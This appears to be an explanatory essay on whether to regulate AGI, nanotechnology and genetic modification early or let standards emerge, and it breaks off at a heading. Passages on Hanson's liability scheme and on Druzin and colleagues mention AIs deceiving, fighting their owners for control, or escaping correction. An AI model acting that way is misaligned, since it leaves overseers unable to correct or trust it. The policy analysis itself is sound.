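# Regulating artificial general intelligence, nanotechnology and genetic modification: early central rules or standards that emerge from practice

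## Background: the problem of when to regulate a new technology

People who study technology governance disagree about who should make the rules for an unprecedented technology, and when. Some argue that a central regulator created before anyone understands the risks will mostly regulate the wrong things, and that workable standards develop through practice. Others argue that waiting is more dangerous, because some harms are permanent and a technology gets harder to control as it spreads. The debate often concerns artificial general intelligence, molecular nanotechnology and genetic modification.

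### The three technologies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system that can do the whole range of mental work that people do, unlike a chess program, which can do only one thing. More precise definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could plausibly meet one of these definitions but not the other. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a review of nine definitions and case studies that treats abilities such as learning new skills as essential and a physical body as optional. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) explains that part of the confusion comes from mixing up how broad a system's abilities are with how strong they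 are. For example, the first large language models were general but not very good, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.

The definitions began to matter more in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, suggested that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected the objections, including one from Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who was sure that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive had named a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted, and scores on a single test can vary with the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3,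 a set of unfamiliar environments that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A legislator who wanted a rule to take effect "at AGI" would therefore have to choose a definition, a test and apparently also the software for running it.

Nanotechnology ordinarily means handling matter at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and it is already used in products such as sunscreens and coatings. Molecular nanotechnology is a far more ambitious idea that goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. He proposed a "molecular assembler", a machine that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond as planned. It could then build objects to an atomic blueprint, including more assemblers. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued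 in print between 2001 and 2003 that basic physical principles make such a machine impossible. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, wrote that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible. Laboratories have carried out single steps of this kind of chemistry with a scanning tunnelling microscope, but this is far from manufacturing. Rules for assemblers would therefore govern a technology that nobody has built, unlike rules for the particles in sunscreen, which regulate existing chemicals.

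Genetic modification means altering an organism's DNA directly in the laboratory, as opposed to selective breeding. Biologists began to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s, and the term now covers crops, bacteria that make medicines, and edits to human embryos. It is by far the most mature of the three technologies. It has also become cheap enough for hobbyists, who by about 2016 could buy a kit based on CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, for around $200.

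### Bill Joy's essay

These technologies are debated together largely because of one magazine article. In April 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy wrote about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and under robotics he included machines that become more intelligent than people. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had already discussed "artificial general intelligence" and self-replicating molecular manufacturing together in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper from the late 1990s, as things military planners were overlooking.

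Joy's main concern, as The Register (2000) summed it up, was destructive self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once, an engineered virus or an assembler that builds more assemblers could spread the damage from a single mistake. Joy also argued that the new technologies would be harder to keep in government hands than nuclear weapons, which in practice had stayed there because they needed rare materials and huge installations. The new dangers were "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups", according to a passage quoted in a press account that IATP carried. Great power would pass to very few people, and nobody could be sure who they would be. Joy's remedy was relinquishment, meaning that researchers should give up some lines of work altogether.

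John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who answered Joy in *The Invisible Future*, granted that he was no Luddite and noted that Einstein and Oppenheimer had also raised alarms about a technology they knew from the inside. But they accused Joy of tunnel vision because he had predicted how the technologies would develop and left out how societies would react to them.

The three technologies have less in common than Joy suggested. Living things reproduce and anyone can copy software, but self-replicating nanotechnology remains hypothetical. In 2008 *Wired* itself reported that none of the three had reached the level his scenario required. His argument about access has held up better, at least for biology, as the $200 kits suggest.

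### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), twenty years before Joy. Early in a technology's life, a society can still change it easily but cannot know what harm it will do, because most effects appear only when many people use it (the information problem). By the time the harm is clear, firms have built plants, customers have formed habits, and many people have an interest in carrying on (the power problem). Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

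The dilemma alone doesn't settle when to regulate, because people who fear bad rules can emphasise the information problem while those who fear entrenchment emphasise the power problem. The answer depends on how serious each problem is in a given case, and there is some evidence on this. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) and judged the tension to be real but less severe than Collingridge's formulation implies.

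New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A novel factory process still burns fuel and emits substances whose behaviour chemists understand, so regulators can predict the effects of its emissions without waiting to observe them. Control still tends to arrive late. Societies began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Parson nevertheless counts most of these cases as successes, provided the environment can withstand the damage without permanent collapse until controls arrive. The dispute over when to regulate is largely about whether that condition holds.

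Parson's other main group of successes consists of complex systems that can fail catastrophically. Collingridge had treated nuclear power as the clearest example of the dilemma. Parson counts it as a success, citing no projected radiation deaths from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and about 4,000 from Chernobyl, against an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal plants in 2010 alone. Nobody could calculate the risks of a reactor well in advance, but unusually good control made up for this. There were few sites, competent organisations ran most of them, engineers could layer safeguards, and hardly anyone opposed strict control in principle. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge the odds of a rare disaster.

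The outlook is worse for what Parson calls weakly defined technologies, such as genetically modified organisms, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Each name covers many activities with different risks. A rule that applies to the whole category will restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and small technical changes can put an activity outside its scope, as happened with clumsy legislative attempts to ban cloning. If Joy was right about access, regulators also lack the advantages they had with reactors, because they cannot inspect ten thousand garages the way they inspect a hundred power stations. They would then have both poor information about the three technologies and poor control over them, which is the worst position in Parson's scheme. This is also a reason to doubt that any single answer fits all three.

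Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies whose mistakes they could correct cheaply, a quality he called corrigibility, and to keep several options open at once. He did not conclude that they should regulate everything early. He preferred a system of many small units to a few huge plants that would be too expensive to abandon. Economists use a related term, option value, for what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open. Genus and Stirling found that writers on responsible innovation frequently cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his thinking. This is unfortunate because his remedies distinguish him from both camps.

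### The precautionary and proactionary principles

The precautionary principle is the view that lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protective measures. It grew out of West German environmental law of the 1970s, when legislators restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests without waiting for conclusive evidence. The best-known version, Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), bars governments from using the absence of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage".

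Both quoted phrases limit the principle, and stronger versions drop them. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in the United States in 1998 called for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The legal scholar Richard Stewart later sorted the many formulations into four versions, from mildest to strictest. The first allows regulators to act under uncertainty. The second has them add a margin of safety below the level at which harm appears, and the third requires the best available technology. The fourth prohibits an activity until its proponent shows that it carries no appreciable risk. People who say they are for or against "the" precautionary principle often mean very different versions of it.

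Max More, a philosopher of the Extropian movement, which favours using technology to extend human abilities, replied to Joy in 2000 with an essay against relinquishment. He gave a fuller answer to precaution in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which puts freedom to innovate first and states that "the burden of proof therefore belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". Under this principle, they have to count the losses a restriction would cause, including the benefits people would never get, and should act on known threats before hypothetical ones. More argues that people who apply precaution imagine the worst about new technology while assuming that doing without it is harmless. He says that applying precaution consistently in the past would have prevented the use of chlorinated water and X-rays.

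This criticism is fair to Wingspread but much weaker against Rio, where cost is part of the test. More notices the cost clause and still rejects every version of the principle. Yet his own text gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones and asks for a trigger that makes officials revisit each decision. A moderate defender of precaution could accept both. They would still disagree about what to do when the risk is unknown. More would consider restrictions only where an impact has "both significant probability and severity", but for a technology without precedent there may be no way to estimate the probability. In that case, More's rule would let the innovator proceed, while the Wingspread rule would call for precautions to protect everyone else.

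### Kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers several different things. Top-down regulation means binding rules, such as speed limits, that a government or an international body sets and enforces. A central body is a single regulator with authority over a whole technology. Some people who fear irreversible harm have proposed one for the whole world.

Soft law consists of codes, guidelines and private standards that set expectations without direct legal force. For example, no statute requires American studios to submit their films for rating, but most cinemas respect the ratings. An emergent standard is a shared technical rule that arises from use, competition or voluntary agreement before any law requires it. For example, Adobe introduced the PDF in 1993, and offices used it widely well before the International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2008.

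Standards also differ in purpose. A compatibility standard lets products work together, as when A4 paper from any mill fits a printer from any factory. A safety standard limits harm, often to people other than the maker or buyer, as a limit on car exhaust does. Companies have more reason to follow compatibility standards voluntarily, because a mill that cuts its paper to an odd size loses customers, while a carmaker that leaves out the exhaust filter saves money and the people who breathe the fumes are not its customers. So the spread of the PDF, a compatibility standard, without a regulator is only weak evidence that safety standards will emerge the same way.

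### What "too early" can mean

Critics of a proposed rule often say it comes too early. They may mean that the technology does not exist yet, as with molecular assemblers. They may mean that it exists but nobody has seen it do harm. Or they may mean that nobody knows which rule would work, which can remain true long after the harm is obvious. Los Angeles had severe smog before the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced it to car exhaust in the 1950s, and an earlier rule would probably have targeted something else.

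Regulators can also focus on the wrong danger. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), describe early railway authorities who worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour but neglected the boilers, which exploded. They see waiting as a decision that also shapes what follows, so they do not treat the railway example as a reason to wait.

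The right response depends on why a rule would be too early. If the technology does not exist, a regulator can watch for it with little effort. If the harm has not appeared, waiting will reveal it, but how much is lost by waiting depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. If nobody knows what rule would work, waiting may not help, and someone has to run tests or try out a rule. In December 2026, a rule for assemblers would be early in every sense, while a rule for genetically modified crops, which have been planted for decades, would be early in hardly any. For AI, the answer depends on whether the rule covers systems already in use or AGI, which nobody has agreed how to recognise.

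## The case against central regulation before the risks are understood

People can oppose early regulation of a technology even if they think it could do harm. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he saw an 80 or even 90 percent chance of superintelligence within 20 years, meaning AI robustly better than people at every kind of mental work. He still opposed most proposals for governing it.

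Sceptics like Ball rely on four arguments, about knowledge, lock-in, untested institutions and discovery. Someone could accept one of these and reject the others. They could agree, for example, that a regulator knows too little to write rules today but still want to set one up to gather information.

### Rules for harms nobody has seen

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued in a 2024 essay that nobody has ever foreseen the social and political consequences of a new technology, from movable type to social media. Sooran's *Cochrane's Law* quotes the essay at length, including a passage that asks whether an aircraft safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules that now govern the Boeing 737 without ending air travel. Engineers and officials worked out those rules over decades, often by learning from crashes. Cochrane expects AI to follow the same path.

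The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that because disrupting a complex society has unforeseen consequences, people urgently need to pay more attention. Cochrane replied, in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy* reprints, that if the consequences are unforeseen, the regulatory state can't do anything about them either. Cochrane is probably right about detailed rules, but some precautions need much less foresight. For example, a fire officer can require theatres to have exits without knowing which one will burn.

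The aeroplane example also makes waiting to regulate look safer than it might be for AI. Early aeroplanes killed a few people at a time, mostly people who had chosen to fly, and engineers could learn from each crash. If a single AI accident could kill millions, it would be too dangerous to rely on learning from accidents.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a more careful version of this argument in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019. He argued that people who wait will know more about the problem and have more resources to spend on it. He imagined giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have founded a field of study and made no progress, because useful work on a problem usually starts from concrete designs.

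Hanson allowed one exception, a scenario known as "foom", in which an AI improves itself so fast that it goes from harmless to uncontrollable at a single moment. Any action would have to come before that moment, and because nobody could predict it, Hanson accepted that this would mean acting now. But he thought the scenario unlikely, because innovation rarely arrives in big lumps. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

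The estimate of a century now looks too long. Seven years after it was made, company executives were announcing that AGI had arrived, and even Ball expects general superintelligence within roughly five to ten years. Hanson said that you want to build up a field "just before you want to use a field", which on current timelines is a reason to start building it.

By the time he wrote Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, Hanson was still doubtful about foom but wanted a policy that didn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He proposed making AI owners pay for certain harms whether or not they had been careless. The law already applies this standard, strict liability, to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. The damages would be

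D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed extra amount and F is a multiplier greater than 1. N counts how many of eight danger signs contributed to the harm, such as self-improvement, intentional deception, or an AI fighting its owners for control of itself. Hanson left M and F open. If M were $1 million and F were 2, an AI that did $10 million of damage with one danger sign present would cost its owner $22 million. The same damage with all eight would cost about $2.8 billion, and owners would have to carry insurance to show they could pay.

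Hanson reasons that for every AI that could take over the world, many others would try and fail, so a company that fears paying for the failures will also take care to prevent a takeover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the foom scenario, said he could see Hanson's liability scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

Hanson's proposal for liability backed by compulsory insurance works only if smaller accidents come first. As a writer in Noema pointed out, nobody can sue over human extinction, and an AI that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Compulsory insurance is also top-down regulation, and a legislature would have to impose it before the harm it was meant to cover. Hanson would leave the choice of precautions to companies and their insurers. So even in his view, not understanding the risks is a much stronger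 argument against detailed rules than against early law in general.

### Lock-in

Ball's main worry is that a legislature that guesses wrong may be unable to reverse its decision. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) explain in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that this happens because companies rebuild their business around a statute, and the work of complying with it creates groups with an interest in keeping it.

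Ball thinks an early AI law could have the wrong target, tools and institutions, according to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him. It might guard against rogue AI when the real problem is concentrated power, regulate models when it should regulate companies, and give the job to bodies that AI interests have captured. Ball's own example is open-source AI models, which anyone can download and run. They might keep a few companies from becoming overwhelmingly powerful, and a rule aimed at other dangers could eliminate them. Ball admitted that open models might instead turn out to be terrible, and he thinks nobody knows enough yet to choose.

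The sceptics' best evidence is the compute threshold, a rule that identifies dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. Dickinson and Frazier object that more and more models cross any fixed threshold, so a rule meant for a few very large models ends up covering ordinary products. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, describes similar trouble with the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters began with rules for deployed systems, then added thresholds at the last minute when general-purpose models became popular. Developers then found that models gave better results if they computed for longer while answering, which a threshold on training doesn't measure.

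Dickinson and Frazier also cite California's flammability rule for furniture, which became a de facto national standard and brought potentially toxic flame retardants into many homes. This is a weaker example, because officials already had long experience with sofas and house fires and still chose a bad rule. It is good evidence that bad rules persist and spread, but not that waiting produces better ones.

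If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want laws that expire unless renewed, that take effect only once an agency can enforce them, and that require a later review of whether they worked. They doubt that politicians will pass such laws, because voters reward visible action. They would rather leave most problems to the courts. Judges already know how to deal with defamation and defective products, and they can adapt old principles case by case. For very large harms, though, lawsuits have the same limits as Hanson's scheme.

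Ball has since become more willing to support legislation. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill aimed at catastrophic harms from the largest models, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. In the meantime, models that reason through a problem before answering had impressed him. His change is consistent with his argument, because SB 53 relies largely on transparency, and a duty to publish information closes off fewer options than a licence does. Publication also reduces the ignorance that makes early rules risky. Leicht, who doubts that anyone knows enough to regulate AI comprehensively, also favours transparency now.

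### A central body with no record

Cochrane complains that people who say "AI should be regulated" rarely say by whom. They seem to imagine a well-informed and disinterested agency. Economists who studied regulation in practice, such as George Stigler and James Buchanan, found that industries often capture it and use it to keep out competitors. Cochrane believes large AI companies are already using safety fears this way against start-ups and open-source developers.

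His evidence is that the predicted harms to consumers and safety didn't appear when the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telephones, starting in the 1970s. But airline deregulation ended federal control of fares and routes and left the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules in force. It is good evidence against having regulators set prices, but little evidence of what happens when nobody sets safety rules.

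Cochrane hadn't changed his mind by July 2026, when sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in signing Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a call to prepare for AI's economic effects. "You have to wait and see," he said on a Cato Institute podcast. He wanted advocates of regulation to identify a market failure first and then show how their rule would fix it. He was especially worried about requiring companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Chatbots are a means of communication, and he expected officials to begin by testing how a model answers questions about Tiananmen Square or the 2020 election. That danger is real if the regulator judges a model's answers, but smaller if it tests only whether the model can help build a weapon. Advocates can also point to a market failure, since the textbook case is a danger to people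 who neither make nor use the product.

In 2026, Ball worried about the secrecy of a voluntary programme, set up by executive order, in which the government, mainly its intelligence agencies, tests new models for 30 days before release under rules that it would classify. Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Ball was "fairly confident this is a mistake". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he described society as a kind of information processor, in which millions of people work out in parallel how to handle each new capability. A few officials with little background in AI can't replace that, and if their standards are secret, nobody outside can point out their mistakes. He prefers to let American states experiment. California, New York and Illinois have arrived at similar transparency rules, though he considers Illinois's ban on AI mental-health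 services a messier law.

People can compare regulators only when there are several. This is a strong argument against a single world body, but a weaker one against a national agency, which people can compare with agencies abroad. Some sceptics of central regulation also worry about regulation by the US states, including Dickinson and Frazier, who fear both a patchwork of fifty statutes and a single large state that ends up writing the rules for everyone else.

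Sceptics of early regulation demand a record of harm before a new technology is restricted, yet they presume that a new agency will do harm when it has no record either. They could answer that customers can refuse a bad product but nobody can refuse a regulator. That answer holds for customers, but not for bystanders, who can't refuse a dangerous product either.

### What use and competition reveal

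Thierer (2014), in *Problems with precautionary principle-minded tech regulation & a Federal Robotics Commission*, responds to proposals for early AI legislation and a federal robotics commission. He proposes instead "permissionless innovation", which would let people innovate without prior approval by default. Governments could restrict a technology in advance only if a thorough cost-benefit analysis showed a clear need. Otherwise, he argues, they should rely on existing law, such as product liability and contracts, together with education, social norms, self-regulation and public pressure. He still favoured regulatory restraint in 2025, when he backed a plan in Congress, voted down 99 to 1 by the Senate, to stop states from regulating AI.

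This case draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no single authority can match what millions of people know between them. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* applies it to AI, arguing that prices, reputations and customers' reactions spread this knowledge, so an industry can correct itself faster than an agency could. Ball gives an example of what planners miss. He predicted much of AI's technical progress, but he was surprised by the popularity of coding agents, which write software largely on their own and found users even among homeschooling mothers.

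Dickinson and Frazier add that lawsuits uncover facts about failures that no one could have known before a product was in use.

Competition works best when the people who find a fault can stop buying the product. A programmer whose coding agent breaks her program switches to a competitor, but she may never learn that the same model helped a stranger plan a cyberattack. As with car exhaust, competition does little about harm to people who aren't customers. Lawsuits help with such harm if someone can trace it and the company responsible still exists to pay for it.

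### Ball's argument about timing

All four arguments assume there will be time to act later. Ball defended this assumption in *The Timing of AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), which he wrote against SB 1047. He argued that waiting is fatal only if three things are all true.

The first is that models suddenly go from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe (roughly $500 million of damage under the bill). Ball found this the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's size than on the attacker's skill, so a modest gain in ability could have very large effects.

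The models would also have to be out of control. Ball saw four ways this could happen:

- The leading model is open-source from the start. Someone would have to spend billions on a dangerous model and then give it away, which he thought highly unlikely.
- A company keeps its model closed but controls it badly. He expected companies to notice misuse, because they can monitor their users.
- Open-source developers such as Meta copy a closed model and release it. He thought their investors and employees, and public scrutiny, would stop them from releasing one that was known to be dangerous.
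- A malicious group or government builds its own. A small group would struggle to afford it, and a hostile state wouldn't care about a lawsuit in California.

Finally, governments would have to remain indifferent while all this happened over perhaps 6 to 18 months, and Ball didn't believe they would. He pointed to the pandemic, when the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks, and to the Defense Production Act, under which he thought it could seize AI companies' computers.

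The argument's structure is sound as far as it goes, because a disaster that needs several things to go wrong is less likely than any one of them. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 20 percent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.8 percent.

The three events probably aren't independent. If companies and governments don't see a leap coming, the companies won't have built safeguards against it and the governments will have had no reason to prepare. Suppose the leap still has a 20 percent chance, but control then has a 50 percent chance of failing, and if it fails, governments have a 50 percent chance of responding too late. The chance of all three is then 5 percent, about six times as high. Dependence could also work in Ball's favour, since a frightening leap might make companies lock the model away and governments act at once, but only if somebody notices it in time.

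Ball also rejects the four routes to loss of control one at a time, although any one of them would be enough to cause it. If four independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 34 percent. His argument about the hostile state is stronger, because the chance of a disaster is no reason to pass a law that couldn't have stopped it.

Whether 0.8 or 5 percent is enough to justify an early rule depends on the size of the possible loss. The rule is worth having if p × r × L is greater than C, where p is the chance of a disaster caused by waiting, r is the fraction of that risk the rule would remove, L is the loss, and C is the rule's full cost, including lost innovation and lock-in. A rule that costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is not worth having against a $500 million loss, even if the disaster is certain, but against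 a $10 trillion loss it is worth having once p exceeds 1 percent. Ball's argument doesn't establish whether p is above that threshold. It is a good argument against expensive rules for moderate harms. To rule out early action against the largest harms, he would need to show that the conjunction is extremely improbable, and he claims only that it is "unlikely".

His third condition is also too narrow, because a government can care a great deal and still be too late. Hashim quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten, who noted that Anthropic had been using its Mythos model internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. In 2024 Ball relied largely on what happens at release and afterwards, but in 2026 he said that companies will increasingly make the most important decisions before any public release. He still trusts the companies. In a debate that Shapira moderated, he opposed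 an agency that would approve AI models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and he doubted that any large developer would release a model that could overthrow the government. He has since joined OpenAI, one of those developers, to work on policy, so he now has a stake in the answer.

In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, which supports Ball on the narrow question of whether the government would be indifferent. He was dismayed by how it was done, and this points to a deeper problem with his case. He relies on a frightened government to act fast, but the lock-in argument warns against hasty rules. Cochrane cites the pandemic as a reason to distrust regulators.

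### Can anyone estimate the risk?

If the possible loss, L, is human extinction, it is so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. They argue that the probabilities used in such calculations have no sound basis.

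Forecasters can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI, or of anything much like it. They can also derive a probability from a model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and physics connects them to the large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and they disagree widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median specialist forecaster gave 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of trying to persuade one another.

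Narayanan and Kapoor show that track records are a poor guide to which forecaster to trust on rare events. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. She exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But her error affects only about one forecast in a hundred, and it barely worsens her score each time because the rare events almost never happen. Showing that she was the worse forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

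Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. They took the same position in 2025, when they argued that AI is a "normal technology" and that societies should concentrate on becoming resilient to it.

The law professor Matthew Tokson replied within weeks in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), pointing out that governments have long regulated risks they couldn't quantify, such as pandemics and climate change. When the odds are unknown and one outcome is catastrophic, he recommends the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks one can roughly estimate the probability of extinction by breaking it into steps and multiplying their probabilities. The steps include building a superhuman AI, failing to align it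 with human goals, and dying out after being displaced by a more capable species, and each has some precedent.

Tokson is right that uncertainty alone doesn't favour inaction, but his own methods are weaker. Maximin ignores probability, so it would forbid almost anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe. To avoid this, he has to limit it to "nontrivial" risks, which requires the probability estimate that is in dispute. Maximin also can't settle the choice if regulating has an equally bad worst case, as it might if a less careful country took the lead. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps has the same problem as Ball's three conditions, because each probability depends on the steps before it.

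Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but one reader asked beneath the essay how they could know that if such risks are impossible to estimate. The same reader thought that a policy should also have to help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to that kind of objection that whoever wants to limit people's freedom bears the burden of proof, since a liberal state shouldn't act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate much of existing law. Better forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about what a government owes to people who doubt the danger and to people who would suffer from it.

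## The case for governing before the risks are understood

People who favour early governance mostly agree with the sceptics that nobody can reliably quantify the largest risks. They want governments to act anyway, because some mistakes are permanent and because the evidence the sceptics are waiting for may not emerge on its own. Their proposals range from basic paperwork requirements to a world regulator with military backing.

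### A central body for all three technologies

In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), James Hughes shared Bill Joy's fear of self-replicating technologies but thought people would never relinquish them. Governments had refused to give up nuclear power along with the bomb, and a ban on dangerous biology would also stop work on vaccines. He proposed treaties backed by agencies that could inspect laboratories and monitor research everywhere, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Machines that print DNA would carry electronic locators and be programmed not to make known pathogens. Satellites might be used to detect the heat of runaway nanomachines, and officials would review some scientific papers before publication.

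Hughes answers the charge that nobody has tried such a thing by arguing that societies dealt with toxic chemicals and dangerous cars in much the same way, through investigation, public pressure, laws and agencies. He concedes that this system differs because it has to be global and preventive: "We must create this regime before the threats emerge." That is a large difference, since car regulators had decades of crashes to study.

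Hughes's closer precedents are arms control treaties, and their record is poor. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The United States and Russia never agreed to let inspectors visit any of their nuclear sites at any time. Hughes calls the progress made by agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency slight. States have already tried weaker versions of his regime and evaded them, which is a bigger problem than its being untested.

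Hughes expected AI to be especially hard to monitor because it needs no recognisable facility. That now looks too pessimistic for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that companies train these models on billion-dollar supercomputers, which are much easier to find than a biology lab in a garage.

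In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, the lawyer Grant Wilson outlined a treaty with extensive legal institutions but no army. A body of experts, modelled on the US Environmental Protection Agency, could require permits, set laboratory safety rules, inspect records and ban a technology. It would act once the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern", and the technology's backers would then have to rebut the concern to continue. States could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote. Special courts would hear scientific disputes, including untestable minority opinions.

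Wilson doesn't directly address the objection that the design is new, but nearly every part of it comes from an existing institution. The voting rule for amendments, for example, comes from the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These precedents give some reassurance that the parts can work, but much less that the whole would, because the Protocol covers a short list of known substances, while Wilson's experts would have to decide which of thousands of research projects might one day be catastrophic.

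Wilson's colleague Seth Baum (2013), in *Seven Reasons For Integrated Emerging Technologies Governance*, argued for a single regime mainly on grounds of efficiency. One body could do all the forecasting, fight the political battles once, and build one set of relationships with industry and universities. It could also build shared expertise in technologies with both good and bad uses, and in risks that arise from research. One transparency rule and one whistleblowing policy could serve all laboratories, since they all have reasons to hide their work and their worried employees have reasons to keep quiet. Baum names few concrete powers for such a body and does not defend relying on an untested regulator.

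The best defence of governing early is Wilson and Baum's short piece *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (2013), which suggests a new international body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty only later. Such a body could do little damage if it turned out to be bad at its job. Wilson and Baum admit that governments are tired of treaties, and that it might take an imminent threat or an actual catastrophe to change their minds.

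The efficiencies Baum describes are real for whistleblowing and forecasting but weaker for the rules themselves because, as Parson observed, the name of each technology already covers activities with very different risks. A single body would also spread its mistakes across all three technologies.

### Harms that allow no second try

All of these proposals rest on the claim that trial and error is too dangerous. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make that case for AI by separating two failures. Developers might fail to align a system, so that it pursues goals they didn't intend, or people might lose the ability to stop or correct it. Either failure alone could be survivable, because people can switch off a misaligned system they still control, and an uncontrolled system with good goals might do no harm. If both happen at once with a system more intelligent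 than its operators, nobody can repair the mistake. With AI, they write, "we may have only one shot at getting this right", whereas climate policy allows for some trial and error.

If they are right, AI can't safely follow the path Cochrane predicts from the history of aviation. Engineers would learn something from smaller AI accidents, but a weak model's failures may be a poor guide to those of a model that can outwit its testers. Bengio and colleagues add that current tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out.

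Small island states faced a similar choice in the 1991 climate negotiations, when the evidence was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's representative, Robert van Lierop, said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that international law already obliges states to act. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has linked precaution to the ordinary duty of due diligence, first for deep-seabed activities and then, in 2024, for greenhouse gases. Whether the duty extends to AI is much less clear. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution is a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to treat precaution as shifting the burden of proof.

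The three would shift it anyway and keep AI products off the market until someone fully understands their possible harms. It's hard to see how any developer could meet that test for a large model, whose inner workings remain mostly opaque. The argument about having only one chance is strong for systems that could escape control, but it doesn't apply to every AI product.

### When losses double

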